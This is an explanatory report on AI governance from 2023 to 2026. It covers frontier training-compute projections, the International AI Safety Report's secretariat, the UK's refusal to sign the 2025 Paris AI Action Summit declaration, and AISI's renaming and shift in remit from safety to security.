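With less than a month of 2026 left, the answer depends on which model was the largest of 2023. Bengio named Inflection-2 as the largest with a publicly reported figure for training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra were larger, although their developers did not disclose the figures. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

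| Baseline from 2023 | Training compute (operations) | 40 to 100 times the baseline | Grok 4 compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 50 times |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 to 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 24 times |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 to 5.0 × 10²⁷ | 10 times |

Grok 4 reaches the projected range only if the baseline is Inflection-2. Gemini Ultra is the fairer baseline, because the projection was about the largest models, not the best documented ones. Epoch AI's estimate of Gemini Ultra's training compute is rough, but even if the true number were half as large, Grok 4 would have used only 20 times as much.

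The trend held for a while. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, about 19 months after Google announced Gemini Ultra, and a tenfold increase in training compute in that time is slightly more than fourfold a year. To reach even the bottom of the range, a company would have needed to train a model with four times Grok 4's compute by the end of 2026.

Anthropic, at least, does not seem to have needed anything that large. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that pushed the frontier forward, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is less than twice the estimate for Gemini Ultra. In a comment on a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions.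 He guessed that a run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Even that run would come too late, and it would use only 30 times the figure for Gemini Ultra.

A company could have trained a larger model in secret, since the leading developers rarely publish these numbers, and the hardware to do it probably exists. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many GPT-4-sized models the largest data centre could train in a month, and expected the Colossus 2 site to more than double that number by the end of 2026. At 40 such runs a month, one site could reach the bottom of the range for Gemini Ultra in about two and a half months. On the public evidence, though, the projection was probably too high.

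AI did not necessarily progress more slowly than the writers expected. McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and argued that compute was a less accurate guide to the frontier than outsiders assumed. Bengio and colleagues had also found that gains increasingly came from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Governments that had used the projection to judge how soon dangerous models would arrive would have been relying on the wrong measure.

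### Who runs it now

When the full report came out in January 2025, the UK promised to provide the secretariat until governments agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". The secretariat was still at AISI a year later, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the report's Office of the Chair. The 2026 report lists nine staff from AISI and five from Mila. AISI also supplies some of the evidence, so it helps to run a review that cites its own model tests. The writers' control over the text is a reasonable safeguard, but moving the secretariat to an international home would remove the problem.

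The UN is one possible home, and it now has its own scientific panel on AI. The panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, ranging from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio's group had narrowed its own 2026 report partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work, which suggests that it expected both to continue.

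The US had a member on the UK-backed report's advisory panel in 2024 and 2025 but is missing from the 2026 list. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nominating countries, one fewer than before, and China is still among them. Most leading frontier AI companies are American, so the government best placed to act on the findings no longer has a nominee reviewing them.

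## Why the UK did not sign in Paris, and its turn from safety to security

The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with France and India as co-chairs. Dozens of governments signed its declaration, but the UK, which had begun the series of summits, did not. Three days later the government replaced "safety" with "security" in AISI's name. Ministers said both decisions reflected British priorities, while some observers thought the UK was falling into line with Donald Trump's new administration.

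### What the Paris declaration contains

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), or the Paris declaration, covers access to AI in poorer countries, trustworthy AI, competition, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. Nine countries, including France, India and Kenya, launched a platform for "public interest AI". The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

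The declaration has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there and promise more work on transparency and the integrity of information. Elsewhere, "safe" and "secure" appear only in lists of adjectives, with words such as "ethical" and "inclusive". The declaration contains nothing on biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of human control or national security. It also leaves out the International AI Safety Report, published 13 days earlier, and the shared risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then.

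On governance, the signatories call for "a global reflection" on subjects ranging from human rights law to intellectual property. They also reaffirm UN plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. A footnote limits the text to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits.

The French president's office listed 57 states as signatories, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia. The Prime Minister of Canada published a list that also includes Cambodia, probably because countries could still sign in the hours after the summit. China signed, although it had not signed in Seoul, and every party to the Seoul Declaration signed except the UK and the US. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had backed the ministers' statement in Seoul, are also missing from both lists.

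Keir Starmer did not attend, and Peter Kyle represented the UK, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that, on the first day, Kyle told Politico the UK was still "in negotiations" with the French. The next day, Downing Street explained why the UK had refused to sign.

### The government's reasons

The government said it agreed with much of the declaration. Its case for not signing, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* and LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported it, had three steps:

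1. The declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance.
2. It did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security and the challenge AI poses to it.
3. Signing it was therefore not in the national interest, which required a balance between opportunity and security.

The complaint about clarity is accurate, since a "global reflection" has no timetable and nobody assigned to carry it out. The text also became slightly vaguer in its last days. In the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft dated 7 February, the signatories had "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance. In the final version they only take note of discussions in other forums. Little else changed, so if the UK asked for stronger wording on security that week, it didn't get it.

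But the UK had accepted the Seoul Declaration, which was similarly vague and included a promise to work through the UN. Vagueness alone seems an unlikely reason to break with every other Seoul signatory except the US, though a new government was free to set a higher standard than Sunak's.

The complaint about national security is better founded, because the Paris declaration was weaker on severe risks than what the UK had signed before. It left out the warnings about weapons and human oversight that ministers had agreed in Seoul. The footnote on civil uses explains why the declaration doesn't mention military AI, an omission the UK had accepted at the earlier summits, but the declaration could still have addressed terrorists or criminals who misuse civilian models.

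A weak declaration can still be worth signing, so the UK's appeal to the national interest depends on how signing would have harmed it. The declaration would have bound the UK to very little. The UK also joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI and backed a separate statement on cybersecurity, as The Guardian reported in an early version of its story. Because the UK could address security in that statement, it had less reason to reject the general declaration for saying too little about the subject.

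Later explanations added almost nothing. The minister responsible said there were areas "we didn't quite agree with", according to MLex's *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*. Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, repeated the original reasons nearly word for word in a July 2025 letter to a member of the House of Lords. She did not identify a passage the UK had wanted to change, or explain whether "practical clarity" meant more international governance or less.

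### Critics of the refusal and critics of the text

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, thought the UK should have signed. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the charity's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, warned that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. He wanted bolder action against AI-generated misinformation, one of the few risks the declaration mentions.

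The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised both the declaration and the UK's refusal to sign it. Before the declaration came out, the institute called it "not strong enough", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025). The institute said the text lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits and any means of holding companies accountable for harm. After the UK refused to sign, the institute's associate director, Michael Birtwistle, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The two criticisms are consistent because the government had not said it was refusing because the text was too weak on safety.

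Others made the same argument. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign such a vague text. The institute's co-founder, Max Tegmark, called the result "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration", according to the Deccan Herald. Herbie Bradley, a former AISI employee, complained in Transformer's *Leaked* that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems.

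Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an Anthropic statement. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure risks from cyber attacks, weapons and autonomous AI. The UK's "harder questions around national security" could have meant something close to this. If the UK had published a similar list, its refusal would have looked like a defence of what it had achieved at Bletchley and Seoul.

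Some support for the refusal to sign had little to do with security. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision because the industry needs more energy and because the UK could keep working closely with American partners. The energy argument did not fit well with the UK's actions, since it had just joined the coalition on sustainability.

### Did the UK follow the US?

JD Vance, the US vice-president, spoke on the summit's second day. In the transcript Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, announced that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He made four points:

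- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the US wanted to be other countries' partner of choice.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free from ideological bias and censorship.
- AI should make workers more productive and create jobs.

Vance also warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. Kyle's department was then planning a law covering the developers of the most powerful models, most of which are American, so the UK had reason to take the warning seriously.

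The speech can't have caused the refusal, because Politico had reported the day before, from unnamed sources, that the UK would not sign. However, Washington's objections were already public by then. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says The Times reported on the first day that the US wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text mentions both the environment and the UN. Fortune (2025) noted that many people had also expected the language on inclusion and digital divides to put off the Trump administration, and that the British refusal was more of a surprise.

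Downing Street denied any connection. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, and the communities minister, Alex Norris, gave the same answer the next morning. These denials do not rule out American influence, because the government could have considered staying close to Washington to be in the national interest. Starmer's spokesperson also claimed not to know the American reasons or position, which is hard to believe when the objections had been in the news since Monday and Kyle had just called the US an "unignorable force".

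The best-sourced account of a motive comes from an anonymous Labour MP, who told The Guardian that the UK had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US". The MP saw a real risk that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would cut off AISI's access to their latest models. This fear was reasonable because AISI had no legal right to that access. Trade was another possible motive, since Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium and the UK did not plan to retaliate immediately. A government source rejected the idea that Britain was trying to curry favour.

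Some evidence also counts against the theory. The UK joined an agreement on sustainable AI at a summit where the US reportedly wanted the environment left out, so it did not simply copy American policy. No public document shows that Washington asked the UK to refuse. Still, unlike the official reasons, the change of administration in Washington explains why the UK would reject this text after accepting the one in Seoul. American opposition was probably the deciding factor, with the weakness of the text making it easy to refuse.

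### What the UK signed in New Delhi

The UK had another chance to apply its Paris standards at the next summit, in India in February 2026. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, led the delegation with Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The UK government (2026) said they would promote AI's benefits for growth, jobs and public services.

The UK and the US did sign the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsing it. It has even less on national security than the Paris text had on safety. Its section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but names no threat. The declaration does not use the word "safety" or mention the earlier summits.

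If the UK refused the Paris declaration because it avoided hard questions about security, it should have refused the New Delhi one too. The UK's objection about governance is slightly easier to reconcile with signing in New Delhi, because that text repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary, promises respect for national sovereignty and leaves out the UN's plans for AI governance. If the UK's real worry in Paris was an unclear commitment to UN processes, India had removed the problem. But Washington reportedly had the same worry, so this reading brings the British position closer to the American one.

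### How AISI became a security institute

Kyle announced AISI's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The day before, Axios had reported the plan and linked it to the Trump administration's move away from safety. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described the change as a way to align more closely with the US. A new defence partnership and research team probably took longer than three days to arrange, so the renaming was unlikely to be a quick reaction to Vance's speech, though the speech may have affected when it was announced.

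The government used "security" for severe risks to the country and its citizens. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle added the possibility that AI could undermine human control, and said that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". Security in this sense covers much of what people at Bletchley had called safety.

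Ministers used "safety" more loosely, for the general aim of preventing harm from AI. On the day the UK refused to sign in Paris, Downing Street still wanted safety "baked into AI from the outset". The word can also cover unfair treatment by an algorithm or damage to public debate, subjects Kyle wanted AISI to avoid.

AISI gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child abuse. AISI would also assess frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed", and to share results with allies when it could not publish them.

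AISI's remit excluded bias, discrimination and freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) assigned those issues to other parts of the department, whose work included a competition for projects that reduce bias in AI. Kyle also said that AISI's work "won't change". Ten days after Munich, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

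The defence links worried Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power. Khlaaf feared that superficial checks would pass models as safe before they were ready for military use, and wanted the evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. In the press release announcing AISI's new name, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The agreement gave the government a commercial interest in a company whose products AISI tests, though it doesn't show that AISI tested Anthropic's models less strictly.

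### Did the research change?

*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) makes the strongest case that the UK turned from safety to security. Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, found that AISI had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and had moved away from phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability". The UK and the US had also proposed renaming the international network of institutes, but the other members rejected the new name at first. Rachovitsa concluded that AISI now focused only on security and had little room to study AI's influence on people.

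These wording changes matter because researchers and grant applicants take them as a guide to what the government wants. But part of Rachovitsa's argument depends on defining AI security narrowly, as protecting AI systems from outside threats. Kyle used the term to mean protecting people from AI, including from models that escape control.

AISI's output also fits Kyle's account better than Rachovitsa's, though not perfectly. The Guardian reported in February 2024 that AISI's initial findings included work on biased outputs from language models, so bias had not always been outside its remit. But the tests it published that May, nine months before the renaming, did not measure bias. Two months after the renaming, AISI awarded its grants for research on systemic safety, including one for a project on disinformation. It has since published a large study of human influence in the journal *Science*,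 on how conversational AI persuades people. It also co-led the network's second and third joint testing exercises, in which the US did not take part.

Following the instruction to test models from anywhere, the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyber skills of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AISI published technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models. Both the comparison and the guidance would also have suited an institute focused on safety.

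AISI's name changed more than its research did. It kept its work on severe risks and added work on crime and defence. The main thing it dropped was its early interest in AI's effects on fairness and individual welfare. Those harms are no longer in the remit of the government's best-resourced team of AI researchers, which is a loss for the people who care most about them.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but warns that its voluntary access to models has come under threat. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government announced changes to legislation and a new incident response system, all under the heading of AI security. A month later AISI still had no legal power to make a company hand over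 a model, the weakness that had worried the Labour MP at the time of the Paris summit.
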